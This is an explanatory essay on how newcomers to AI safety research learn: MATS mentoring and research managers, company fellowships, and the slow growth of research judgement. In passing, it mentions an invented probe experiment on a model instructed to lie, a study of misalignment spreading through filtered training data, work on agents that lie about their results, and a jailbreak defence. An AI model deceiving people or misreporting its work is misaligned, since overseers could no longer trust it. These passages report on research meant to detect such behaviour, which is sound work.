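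One fellow who attended from January to March 2026 described the experience in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*. They had no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a major conference, and had never used a GPU, the kind of chip that runs large neural networks. It is one person's enthusiastic account, but it describes the weekly routine in detail.

### Finding a mentor and a project

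MATS has several tracks, such as empirical research, theory, and policy and governance. Each track is divided into streams, led by one or more mentors who set the research agenda. Applicants pick tracks first, and those who pass MATS's screening then apply to particular streams, whose mentors rank them. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 600 went on to choose streams, and around 120 received offers. Depending on the stream, the process can include a coding test, a work test or an interview. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, by an applicant for the autumn program, also describes a test of research taste, in which applicants read about a fictional AI-related scenario, proposed hypotheses and decided which follow-ups mattered most.

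Choosing a stream settles much of what a fellow will work on, and mentors differ in how they settle the rest. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. A biosecurity mentor in the autumn program let fellows design almost any project in the area, as long as the mentor agreed.

Anthropic's stream begins with a pitch session. In summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations were due to present projects they wanted done. Fellows had about a week to try some out before listing their preferences. From the second week, they worked with whoever had pitched their project.

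The fellow who wrote the retrospective joined Team Shard, led by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. The team spent about five of its 12 weeks running small experiments to find a project worth doing. Most other teams, as far as the fellow could tell, considered one or two projects for two weeks at most. A longer search leaves less time for results, but it gives fellows practice at choosing a project, which those assigned one may not get until much later.

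### The weekly routine

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages on Slack. A research manager in London gives the default as 30 minutes in *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, so the amount evidently varies. Turner meets with each fellow for about 45 minutes and holds a weekly team lunch. At the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, two or three hours a week is not unusual.

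The most important part of Team Shard's week was the Thursday morning meeting, where the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present their experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. They kept all their slides in one file, newest first, so they could return to earlier results. The fellow also recommends an appendix with examples of the prompts and training data. In the fellow's words, "Thursday was where experiments went to die and then be reborn again". The fellow sometimes found it crushing to learn that a full day had gone into something that could never have worked, but the feedback was precise.

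The mentors were mostly busy with their own jobs between meetings. The fellow advises answering a mentor's Slack message quickly, because the mentor probably has a few free minutes then and midweek feedback is valuable.

The mentors also pushed the team to work faster. At first the fellow ran experiments overnight, until they realised that 32 GPUs could do in half an hour what two did in eight hours. Both approaches use 16 GPU-hours, but the faster one leaves time to correct a mistake and try again the same day. At the time, MATS budgeted $1,000 a week per fellow for computing, and has since doubled this.

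Most fellows seemed to work 10 to 12 hours a day from Monday to Friday and a few more hours at weekends, while MATS provided housing and meals. Twelve weeks at that pace include far more practice than 12 weeks of studying after work, which affects any comparison of how fast people learn.

### An illustrative meeting

The following meeting is an invented example. A fellow is investigating whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity, can detect when the model is lying. The fellow asked the model 1,000 factual questions, telling it to answer half honestly and half dishonestly, and trained a probe on 800 of the answers. On the other 200, the probe is right 92% of the time. The fellow brings a plot of the probe's accuracy at each layer of the model, with a dashed line at 50% marking the accuracy of guessing.

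The mentor asks about the dashed line at 50%, which marks the accuracy of guessing. The probe clearly beats it, but so would a probe that detected some other difference between the two sets of answers. The mentor and mentee read a few answers together and notice that the false ones are longer, because the model adds details to make them convincing. The probe may only be detecting length, so 50% is the wrong baseline.

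The fellow had planned to repeat the experiment on a larger model, which would take three days. The mentor suggests first spending ten minutes training a classifier on only the word count of each answer, using the data the fellow already has. If word count alone gives 90%, the plot is poor evidence that the probe detects lying, and a larger model would probably have the same problem. If it gives 55%, length can't explain much of the result. The fellow would still have to check that the probe isn't just detecting the instruction to lie, but the project would look more promising.

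The fellow has also been comparing four ways of training the probe. The best beats the worst by one percentage point, or two answers out of 200. The mentor advises dropping this comparison. A bigger test set would make it more precise but wouldn't help explain what the probe detects, and the mentor has heard that another group is about to publish a much larger version.

The fellow could have learned some of this from a text. Many guides recommend a strong baseline, and the fellow may have read one and agreed with it before drawing the baseline at 50%. But a guide can't give feedback on the fellow's own work, such as a question about that line in the plot. Another fellow might have asked that question just as well as the mentor.

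Nobody had published the news about the other group, so it wasn't in any text. The Team Shard fellow heard similar news from other fellows over dinner, and so avoided pursuing two good ideas that other people were already working on.

The decision to drop the comparison is the hardest part to put in writing. A rule such as "stop work that won't affect your main conclusion" is easy to state, but someone still has to judge what will affect it. The fellow hears a more experienced person make that judgement about a project the fellow knows well, and can ask for the reasons. In a 12-week program with weekly meetings, this happens perhaps a dozen times.

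Mentors can also provide resources and contacts as well as knowledge. In a testimonial in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalls that the team's mentor, Ethan, got them access to more models and a large computing budget, and introduced them to people who became collaborators.

### Research managers

MATS also assigns each fellow a research manager, who usually meets them every week. MATS tried out the role in autumn 2023 with fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. Each week, a staff member asked each fellow about their progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez found these summaries almost as useful as his own one-to-one check-ins.

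In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes describes being a research manager in London in 2025. Holmes met each fellow for about half an hour a week to talk through results and set goals. The two of them also prepared for the mentor meeting by working out what the fellow was unsure about and needed from the mentor. Reviewing drafts, tidying meeting notes and solving practical problems took about another hour per fellow. Holmes often didn't need to understand the project in technical depth, because asking a fellow about their priorities or doubts could be enough to help.

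Holmes had to make a conscious effort to push back. A manager who is too supportive early in a project can let a fellow keep running experiments they won't learn anything from. In the illustration, a research manager could have asked what the fellow would conclude if the larger model gave the same result, and the fellow might have noticed the problem before the mentor did.

Fellows may also tell a research manager things they would hide from their mentor. A mentor's endorsement helps decide whether a fellow gets into the extension, so admitting to being stuck can feel risky. Managers report to mentors on progress, but Holmes lists removing sensitive details from the notes as part of the job.

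Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, writes in a MATS post that fellows estimate research management helps them get 18% more done on average. With about six fellows per manager, that would equal roughly the work of one extra fellow. Filan considers it plausible, but not obvious, that these numbers are accurate. In winter 2023–24 the average estimate was 14% and the median 10%, so a few high estimates probably pulled the average up. One fellow commented under the post that their manager had more than doubled their productivity.

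### The plan, the poster and the extension

About halfway through the program, fellows usually submit a written research plan. In winter 2023–24, former fellows graded these plans out of 100. They gave up to 20 points for explaining which risk from AI the project addressed, 40 for how the work would reduce that risk, and 40 for the planned activities and results. The reasons for doing the project therefore counted for 60 of the 100 points, whereas people doing ARENA's exercises don't have to work out such reasons because the exercises are chosen in advance.

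At the end, fellows present a poster at a symposium attended by other AI safety researchers. There, the fellow in the example would have to defend the choice of baseline to people who hadn't heard the mentor's reasoning.

Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months with funding and continued mentoring. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and the poster. MATS says that about 75% of all fellows go on to the extension and that it accepts more than 80% of applicants. The two figures are consistent if nearly all fellows apply.

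Much of the training happens during the extension. If three-quarters of fellows stay for six months after a three-month program, the extension accounts for 60% of fellows' total time at MATS, and longer extensions raise that share. MATS expects fellows to work much more autonomously by then. Fellows who did the extension in 2024 generally felt that they had only just built up momentum by the end of the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results.

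In August 2026 MATS also opened applications for a separate Residency, which supports researchers for 6 to 24 months.

### How mentors differ

Arthur Conmy of Anthropic, a former fellow, holds a one-hour group meeting each week and often arranges extra calls. He tells applicants in MATS's *Arthur Conmy* that he likes to be quite involved in projects, and that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to carry one out quickly. The biosecurity mentor who gives fellows so much freedom meets them for half an hour twice a week, offers strategic advice and won't debug code. A fellow who mainly needs to become a better programmer might learn more from a month at ARENA than from either mentor.

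The best-documented stream belongs to Neel Nanda, whose tutorials ARENA uses. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. His stream adds an online exploration phase before the main program. Ha (2025) announced in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* that about 32 people would spend five weeks in this phase, from February 2 to March 6, and about eight of them would continue to the 12 weeks in person, from June 1 to August 21.

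In the previous round, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent Nanda a write-up. Those he chose then spent three weeks preparing part-time by reading papers, going to talks and doing small projects together that took a few days each. For the last two weeks they worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint, and Nanda based his final choice largely on the results. The successful candidates then worked in pairs on a paper, and each pair met with him for an hour and a half every week.

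The sprint shows Nanda how people do research when they don't know the answer, which is hard to judge from a CV. It also lets two people find out whether they work well together before they commit to 12 weeks.

The exploration phase falls between a bootcamp and a mentored program, since participants work on open problems with other people but get little of the mentor's time. Nanda warns applicants that there is one of him and more than 30 of them, that they will have to organise their own learning, and that some find the competition very stressful. About three in four don't go on to his research phase, but they may still benefit. In summer 2025, five of them found other mentors at MATS, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Conmy also interviews sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take.

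### What fellows say helped

In winter 2023–24, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the rest named the other participants. The program had 63 fellows then, about half as many as in summer 2026, so those answers may not describe it today.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its former fellows, including some from its first cohort and many from the latest ones. It asked them how the program had contributed to what they did afterwards, and 123 replied.

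| How MATS helped | People who named it |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill comes first in the survey table by a small margin, although MATS's summary ranks connections and a stronger résumé above it. The summary's ranking is more reasonable if résumé, connections and references are grouped, because together they received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. All three help a person get hired without necessarily making them a better researcher.

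The retrospective sets similar priorities, advising newcomers not to apply for jobs during the main program, because their time is better spent doing good work and earning a strong reference from their mentor.

The survey can't show how much the mentors taught. It was voluntary, and MATS warns that the people who replied were mostly engaged and successful. The list also has no separate entry for a mentor's guidance. Someone who chose "increased skill" might have learned from a mentor, from other fellows, or from three months of full-time practice.

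Testimonials are more specific, though mentors and programs naturally publish the flattering ones. Turner quotes a former member of Team Shard, who wrote, "I learned how to make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain."

### Where mentoring breaks down

Some mentors aren't available or involved enough. In winter 2023–24, one fellow met their remote mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end, and mostly reported on work done alone. Another said their mentor knew the project only in outline, which left plenty of freedom but too little guidance, though this fellow got enough help from another participant and a research manager. These were minority complaints, as fellows that winter rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average.

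Mentors usually step back further during the extension. MATS studied the 2024 extension, which lasted four months and had 36 fellows. Research managers were more helpful than in the main program, largely because mentors were less engaged and fellows had to be more independent. Former fellows advised newcomers to ask their mentors in advance how much support to expect, and to have a plan in case the mentor was absent. Some had also felt isolated. The study's two surveys received only 16 and 18 replies, so these results are suggestive at best.

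A research manager can keep a project moving, ask about its weak points and find someone who knows more, but Holmes says guidance on the research itself comes mainly from mentors. Managers also don't always know who else a fellow should talk to. During the 2024 extension, some fellows were building on an earlier fellow's research without knowing that person, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

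A mentor who is available can still be a poor match. One fellow in winter 2023–24 wanted to discuss the purpose of the work, while their mentor wanted them to focus on coding, and the fellow realised this too late. Such mistakes are hard to recover from in a short program, since someone who changes projects after five weeks of the ten-week version has only five weeks left. The trial week in Anthropic's stream and the sprint in Nanda's both give people a chance to notice a bad match earlier.

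Fellows may also depend too heavily on one person's views. A newcomer can't easily tell which of a mentor's opinions most of the field shares, and has a reason not to argue with someone who will write their reference. Mentors also change their minds. Since mid-2024, Nanda has become more pessimistic about ambitious attempts to fully understand neural networks, and more optimistic about using interpretability for practical safety problems. Someone who relied on his judgment of what was worth studying in 2023 may have learned a view he no longer holds.

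No one seems to have measured how often this happens at MATS. Fellows can get other opinions from research managers, people in other streams and symposium visitors, and some mentors encourage disagreement. Another former member of Team Shard told Turner that they had learned to form their own opinions about alignment and test them with experiments.

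## Research fellowships run by AI companies

Many MATS mentors work at AI companies, so a newcomer can learn from researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind without joining a company-run program. Anthropic and OpenAI have started their own fellowships anyway. The company pays the fellows and supplies the mentors, and Anthropic may offer fellows a job at the end. The work resembles a MATS project more than a job at the company, because fellows mostly use tools that outside researchers can also get.

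### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began its Fellows Program as a pilot in March 2025. It planned to take 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career technical professionals, for six months and wanted each to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. Fellows now stay for four months and choose from projects that mentors pitch, as in Anthropic's stream at MATS.

Applicants don't need a PhD or any experience with machine learning, but few get in. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) gives an acceptance rate of about 1.6% from more than 2,000 applications, citing a LessWrong post. The rate for MATS's summer 2026 program was about 5.5%. Anthropic can't sponsor visas for fellows, so they must already have permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada. MATS sponsors visas for people who need them.

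In April, OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work remotely or at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. There are no results yet.

| | MATS, from January 2027 | Anthropic Fellows, from January 2027 | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, then a possible 6–12 months | 4 months, possibly longer | Just under 5 months |
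| Stipend | $1,250 a week, plus housing and meals | $4,615 a week | Monthly, amount not announced |
| Computing | $2,000 a week | About $15,000 a month | API credits and other support |
| Expected output | Research plan and poster | Public output, such as a paper | Paper, benchmark or dataset |

Anthropic's stipend is equivalent to $240,000 a year. It may attract experienced engineers who couldn't afford to spend three months at MATS, and they would probably do well afterwards whatever the program taught them.

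The gap in computing money between MATS and Anthropic is smaller than it looks, because MATS fellows can ask for more than the standard budget of about $8,700 a month. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* reports that a few fellows running reinforcement learning experiments spent over $40,000 in three months. Anthropic budgets close to that amount for the same period.

OpenAI's announcement drew criticism for its timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that it came hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, and added that the fellowship keeps outside researchers "at arm's length". The loss of those teams has a more practical effect on newcomers, because mentors have to come from the staff who remain. OpenAI named no mentors in its announcement. Anthropic listed 15 potential mentors when it advertised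 its places for summer 2026, including Jan Leike, who led one of the dissolved OpenAI teams with Ilya Sutskever until 2024.

### What fellows have published

Anthropic's fellows wrote some well-known papers. *Subliminal Learning* is by Minh Le, Alex Cloud (one of the leaders of Team Shard at MATS) and others. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment spread in the same way, even when they rigorously filtered the data, but only if the two models had the same base model.

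Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng of Anthropic mentored Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, who worked on AI agents that look for flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents found exploitable flaws worth $4.6 million, as well as two that nobody had known about. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released open-source tools for drawing attribution graphs, which partly reveal the internal steps a model takes to produce an output. Anyone can now use these tools on supported models, so learners no longer need a fellowship to get this kind of know-how.

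Anthropic picked these examples to attract applicants, so a typical fellow's project is probably less striking. Fellows also start from their mentors' ideas, so the papers are weak evidence of whether the fellows could have found the questions themselves.

### What fellows can't see or use

Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs. OpenAI is stricter, and gives its fellows API credits but no access to internal systems. With an API, a fellow can send prompts to a company's model and read its answers, but usually can't examine the model's internal activity or training data. Fellows doing interpretability research therefore need an open model.

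Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that their safety team at Google DeepMind can use frontier models, information about how the company produced them, and a lot of computing power, which allows research that would be hard to do elsewhere. But they also say that they often have ideas for projects that would gain little from being inside a company, and they encourage staff who want to advise outside researchers to do so. This concession is more believable because Farquhar and Shah were trying to recruit people and had reason to emphasise the advantages of working inside.

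Subliminal learning illustrates what a fellow can and can't find out. Someone with open models can establish that a trait spreads only between models with the same base. To judge how much this matters for Claude, they would also need to know which of Anthropic's models are trained on the outputs of which others. An employee on the right team could look this up, but a fellow would have to ask their mentor, who might not be free to answer.

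Fellows can learn other useful things from staff, such as which approaches a team tried and dropped, or which results on small models didn't hold up on larger ones. A mentor could explain most of this in a few sentences, just as someone could state the length of the capacitor lead in Collins's lasers. The main obstacle is confidentiality, which would also limit what the company could put in a written curriculum.

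Running a large training job is harder to teach, because people learn it mainly by practice. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, $15,000 rents about seven of them for a month. Companies train their largest models on many thousands of chips, some of which will fail during the run. Staff have to notice each failure, find its cause and decide whether to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. A mentor can describe this work, but a fellow has no cluster of that size to practise on, so there is little substitute for a job at one of the few organisations that train such models.

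Only employees also learn to work in the company's internal code, but this probably matters less to a fellow's education. Some of the habits they learn, such as changing a large program without breaking other people's work, are common to all software companies. The rest is of little use to anyone who later works elsewhere.

These limits may give fellows a skewed sample of what safety staff do. Farquhar and Shah expect their team to spend a growing share of its effort on applying its research, and much of that work requires internal access. Fellows can still contribute from outside. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks, and Anthropic made this a key part of the protections on its released models. But employees presumably did most of the work of integrating it into the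 company's systems, and the fellow would have learned about that part second-hand.

Fellows also spend less time around staff than the program's name might suggest. In 2026, Anthropic's fellows had shared workspaces in Berkeley and London, which mentors visited. The fellows therefore sat mostly with each other and had fewer chances to pick up unspoken habits from staff.

### Residencies and other programs with closer access

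Even a short fellowship can include access to internal tools. The advertisement for Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts four months alongside the company's research teams, from January to May 2027, with access to internal evaluation tools as well as frontier Claude models. They won't be Anthropic employees either. Their job is to test and improve Claude's reasoning in their own fields, which would be difficult without those tools, whereas a safety fellow can do a lot with an open model. Companies seem to base access on what a project needs as well as how long someone will stay.

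Anthropic has also created a Residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. Residents stay for six weeks to six months, preferably in the San Francisco offices, and earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic doesn't expect them to know machine learning when they arrive. The Residency combines time for self-study with regular one-to-one guidance from a mentor. Applications closed on November 22, 2026, and it will be a while before anyone can say how well the combination works.

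Google DeepMind doesn't seem to run its own safety fellowship. Its *Student Researcher Program* places students with a host team in a Google office for 12 to 24 weeks, which gives them the daily contact with staff that Anthropic's fellows mostly lack. But the program covers AI research in general, and only university students can apply. Newcomers can work with the company's safety researchers through MATS. According to MATS's *Google DeepMind*, Victoria Krakovna is a mentor in a London stream whose possible projects include finding out why agents lie about their results.

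OpenAI ran a more general residency in 2025 that lasted six months and paid at a rate of $210,000 a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025). It's unclear whether it has continued in 2026.

### A four-month job trial

Anthropic has published several figures on what its fellows go on to do, and they don't all count the same people.

| What Anthropic reports | Whom it counts |
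|---|---|
| Over 80% produced papers | First cohort, 2025 |
| Over 40% joined Anthropic full-time | First cohort, 2025 |
| Over 65% published work from the fellowship | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 |
| Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time | Past cohorts, total not given |
| 25–50% received a full-time offer | Previous cohorts, total not given |

If the first cohort had the 10 to 15 fellows that Anthropic planned for, Anthropic's figures mean that 9 to 13 of them produced papers and 5 to 7 joined the company. In a cohort this small, a couple of different decisions would have changed the percentages a lot. The later figures cover many more people (65% of 200 fellows is 130).

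The drop from 80% to 65% doesn't necessarily mean the program has become worse at producing research. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and some of the 200 may not have finished. But "published work" sounds like a broader category than papers, which would tend to raise the later figure.

The 35% and 40% in the table are fellows who took a job, while Anthropic's advertisement for January 2027 places gave the share who had received an offer, which was 25–50% in previous cohorts. If no cohort had an offer rate above 50% and more than 35% of all fellows joined, at least 70% of those with offers accepted.

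Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in a full-time role there and tells them that strong performance may show they are a good fit, so the fellowship is partly a long job trial. Over four months, Anthropic can see how a fellow works, including what they do when an experiment fails, and ask the mentor whether they would want the fellow as a colleague. By contrast, Farquhar and Shah's team at Google DeepMind chooses its staff through a screening interview, about four longer interviews and some final ones to match people with teams.

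The 35% rate doesn't measure how much fellows learn. A fellow who arrived already able to do the job and learned almost nothing would count towards it if four months of good work won an offer from people who would have overlooked their CV. It would exclude a fellow who learned an enormous amount and then took a post at a university. The rate also depends on how many researchers Anthropic wants to hire that year, which has nothing to do with how well its mentors teach.

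The hiring figures are still more informative than participants' ratings of their own skills on the last day of a course. A company that hires someone on a full salary after seeing four months of their research has good grounds for thinking they can do useful work. So at least a third of fellows could probably do useful work at Anthropic by the end. But the hiring rate doesn't measure how much of that ability they gained during the fellowship.

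A trial can be valuable to fellows even if it teaches them little. Anthropic has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, some of whom might not have got far with an ordinary application. Anthropic says it has also helped many fellows into safety work elsewhere, but it gives no number and doesn't report how many wanted to stay but received no offer.

The prospect of a job may also affect what fellows practice. Someone hoping for an offer has a reason to choose a project likely to produce a paper within four months over an idea of their own that might fail. They would then get better at carrying out research but have less practice choosing it. MATS fellows who need a reference face a milder form of this pressure, though they can spend the extension on a riskier idea. Nobody seems to have asked Anthropic's fellows how much this influenced them.

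## Why research judgement is slow to learn

People take longer to learn to choose experiments than to run them, which Neel Nanda attributes to slower feedback. People improve by trying something and finding out how it went, which in research may take a few minutes or several months. If he is right, a mentor should help most with the skills for which a learner would otherwise wait longest for feedback.

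Nanda's idea of research taste includes both choosing a project and making smaller decisions, such as which odd result to pursue or which experiment would convince a sceptic. He thinks that talent plays a part but that people mostly learn taste, and do so slowly because they get little feedback on it.

### From minutes to months

In 2025 Nanda sorted the skills of an interpretability researcher by how long feedback takes. The table gives the main ones.

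| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing experiment code, running and debugging it, reading the result of a single experiment |
| Days | Designing a good experiment, judging whether results support a conclusion, exploring without getting stuck, writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, deciding whether to continue or change direction, recognising a bad idea without trying it |
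| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

One activity can give feedback at several of these speeds. The imaginary fellow who trained a lie-detecting probe could see its 92% accuracy immediately. Without the mentor, they might have taken weeks to learn that the probe was possibly just measuring answer length, perhaps when a reader of the finished write-up pointed it out.

Written exercises are most useful for the skills in the first row, where ARENA's automatic tests shorten the wait for feedback to seconds. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, because teaching material is plentiful, experiments need little computing power and results come quickly. But he thinks people acquire taste much faster with a mentor. He tells beginners who don't have one to set taste aside at first and borrow a question, for instance by extending a published paper.

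Nanda was advertising his MATS stream when he gave this advice, so he had a reason to praise mentoring. But he has also written many of the free tutorials that let people learn without him, and he says that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have poor taste.

### Four lessons a year

If a learner's projects each take three months, and they discover only at the end whether the question was a good one, they get feedback on four questions a year. Even that feedback is hard to interpret, because a newcomer's project can fail because the idea was bad or because of a bug that nobody found.

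Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, suggests a way around this in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). He advises learners to write down a list of research ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they disagree about. Someone who brings ten ideas a week to a 12-week program gets 120 provisional ratings. Testing that many ideas at four projects a year would take 30 years.

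A rating is worse feedback than a finished project, as Olah acknowledges, but a rough calculation suggests how much worse it can be and still help. Say the learner wants to know whether one kind of idea succeeds more often than another, and the mentor's verdict on any idea is right with probability *p*. If the errors are random, they shrink the apparent difference between the two kinds of idea by a factor of 2*p* − 1. The number of verdicts that carry as much information as one real outcome is then about

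1 / (2*p* − 1)²

If a mentor is right 75% of the time, four verdicts are worth one finished project, so 120 verdicts are worth 30 projects. At 60%, one project is worth 25 verdicts, so 120 verdicts are worth about five projects. At 55%, they are worth little more than one, and at 50% they are worth nothing. A mentee who gets verdicts on ten ideas a week can therefore learn a lot even from a moderately reliable mentor, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the mentor's accuracy approaches 50%.

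The formula treats a verdict as a yes or no, but a mentor can also give reasons. To learn more from those reasons, Nanda recommends that learners rate their own ideas before seeing the mentor's ratings, then ask about the largest differences. They can also write down what they expect the mentor to say before a meeting, and afterwards repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they missed. Guessing first matters because almost any advice sounds obvious in hindsight, so a learner who never guessed can't tell whether they would have thought of it.

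### When the mentor is wrong

The formula also assumes that the mentor's errors are random. If a mentor consistently undervalues one kind of idea, more verdicts will only make the learner more confident in that mistake.

A fellow could have learned such a mistake from Nanda, who has since changed his mind about some of his own research. His 2025 advice lists interpretability fads that were popular for a year or so before researchers ran into their limits. The list includes his own research on small models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, and a series of papers that made small improvements to sparse autoencoders (tools that split a model's internal activity into more readable parts), some of which he worked on.

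Some researchers think newcomers should ignore their mentors. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, who said that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless. Sergey Gorbunov gave graduate students similar advice. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. Copying a mentor is also probably less harmful for a beginner, whose own guesses are close to random, than for someone with a few successful projects behind them.

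*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude. The proposals were grouped in sets of three, and four researchers scored each set. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, their preference matched those of the other pair 68% of the time, though this figure is based on only 65 comparisons. Across all levels of confidence, discussion didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards.

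The recorded discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. A learner who receives only a score can't tell which of these reasons applies. If the mentor has misread the idea, the learner should explain it again. If they expect different results, an experiment might settle it. It therefore seems worth asking mentors for their reasons and how sure they are.

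Mentors may well agree more than these researchers did. The raters had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The proposals had also passed several rounds of filtering, so many may have been about equally good. A MATS mentor usually knows the area better and can question the fellow about the idea.

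Researchers can also agree with each other and be wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 language-processing researchers pairs of methods from published papers and asked them to predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five people who knew the topic judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The best person on each topic was right 60% of the time overall, but Wen and colleagues identified those people from the same answers, which inflates that figure.

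By the formula, 25 verdicts from an expert who is right 60% of the time would match one real outcome, and the panels' verdicts would be worthless. However, the sample was small, Wen and colleagues had picked difficult pairs, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each. I know of no similar record for alignment mentors, though MATS could easily collect one. Mentors could predict in the first week whether each project's main hypothesis would hold up, and MATS could check the predictions at the end. With 120 fellows in a cohort, one summer would give a reasonable first estimate.

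Such a record would still measure only whether an idea works, and alignment researchers also have to judge whether it matters. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as good. They argue that alignment involves many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as tests of a model's honesty, and have to judge how much these reveal about the real danger.

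Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about research done by AI systems, but the problem affects human mentors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Alignment researchers can't rely on being corrected before a mistake does serious harm. By the end of a three-month project, a learner may know that their question had a clear answer, but they will know much less about whether the answer makes AI safer. Senior researchers disagree sharply about this, and some think whole lines of their colleagues' work are nearly useless. A mentor can explain one side of that dispute well, but a learner shouldn't treat the mentor's view as if experience had tested it.

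### Putting judgement into writing

Many people have tried to write research judgement down. The *Research Taste* index page on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers often post, has about 30 posts. They include a list of 11 heuristics for choosing alignment projects, a longer piece on the same subject by Ethan Perez and two others, a research journal by Thomas Kwa, and two people's account of their first project in a research incubator. Such material can help by describing good judgement or by giving readers a way to find out whether their own judgement was right.

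Much of Nanda's writing on taste describes what he notices in himself. For example, a good experimental design feels clean and reliable to him, while a bad one leaves him able to think of many other explanations for the result. This gives readers something to look for, but a beginner may feel that a design is clean because they haven't thought of the other explanations yet. To find that out, they need feedback from someone else or a later result.

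Lists of heuristics have a similar weakness. Olah passes on the suggestion to imagine that another group has just published the paper you have in mind, and ask whether you'd be excited to read it. This is a good question, but answering it well depends on the taste that the reader is trying to develop. Heuristics also conflict. Andy Matuschak warns against rushing to carry out an idea as soon as it looks feasible, because waiting often leads to a deeper version, while Nanda tells beginners to stop looking for the best project and just start one. Each piece of advice suits some learners, and a mentor who knows the learner can say which applies.

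More specific rules work better. Nanda suggests trying another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering a different project after two days. A learner can follow this rule by tracking their time and what they learn. This won't show them whether they were right to stop, but it forces a decision they might otherwise put off for weeks.

Recorded research sessions show some of what papers leave out. Nanda has posted several videos of himself doing research, partly to show how fast he thinks people should work during early exploration. At that stage, he recommends making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick enough. Viewers can see how an experienced researcher reacts to a confusing result. If they pause the video and guess the next step, they also get some feedback, because they find out whether Nanda does the same. But they can't find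 out what would have happened if he had followed their suggestion, which may have been just as good.

Post-mortems give learners feedback on their own decisions, which makes them more useful than reading about somebody else's project. Nanda recommends spending at least an hour after each small project on what worked, what didn't and what to do differently. Post-mortems work better if learners wrote down their reasons for each big decision in advance, since people easily forget how confident they were in an idea that failed. Learners can get more of these lessons without a mentor by running shorter projects. Someone who works in two-week sprints can hold about 25 post-mortems a year, compared with four for someone whose projects take three months. But short projects give little practice at judging ideas that need that long.

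In the exercises that come closest to replacing a mentor's verdicts, learners make predictions. Nanda suggests reading a paper's introduction, predicting its methods and main results, and then reading on to compare. This takes minutes and works with any paper the learner hasn't read. Olah adds that researchers have many more ideas than they can try, and when someone else publishes one, they can compare the result with what they expected.

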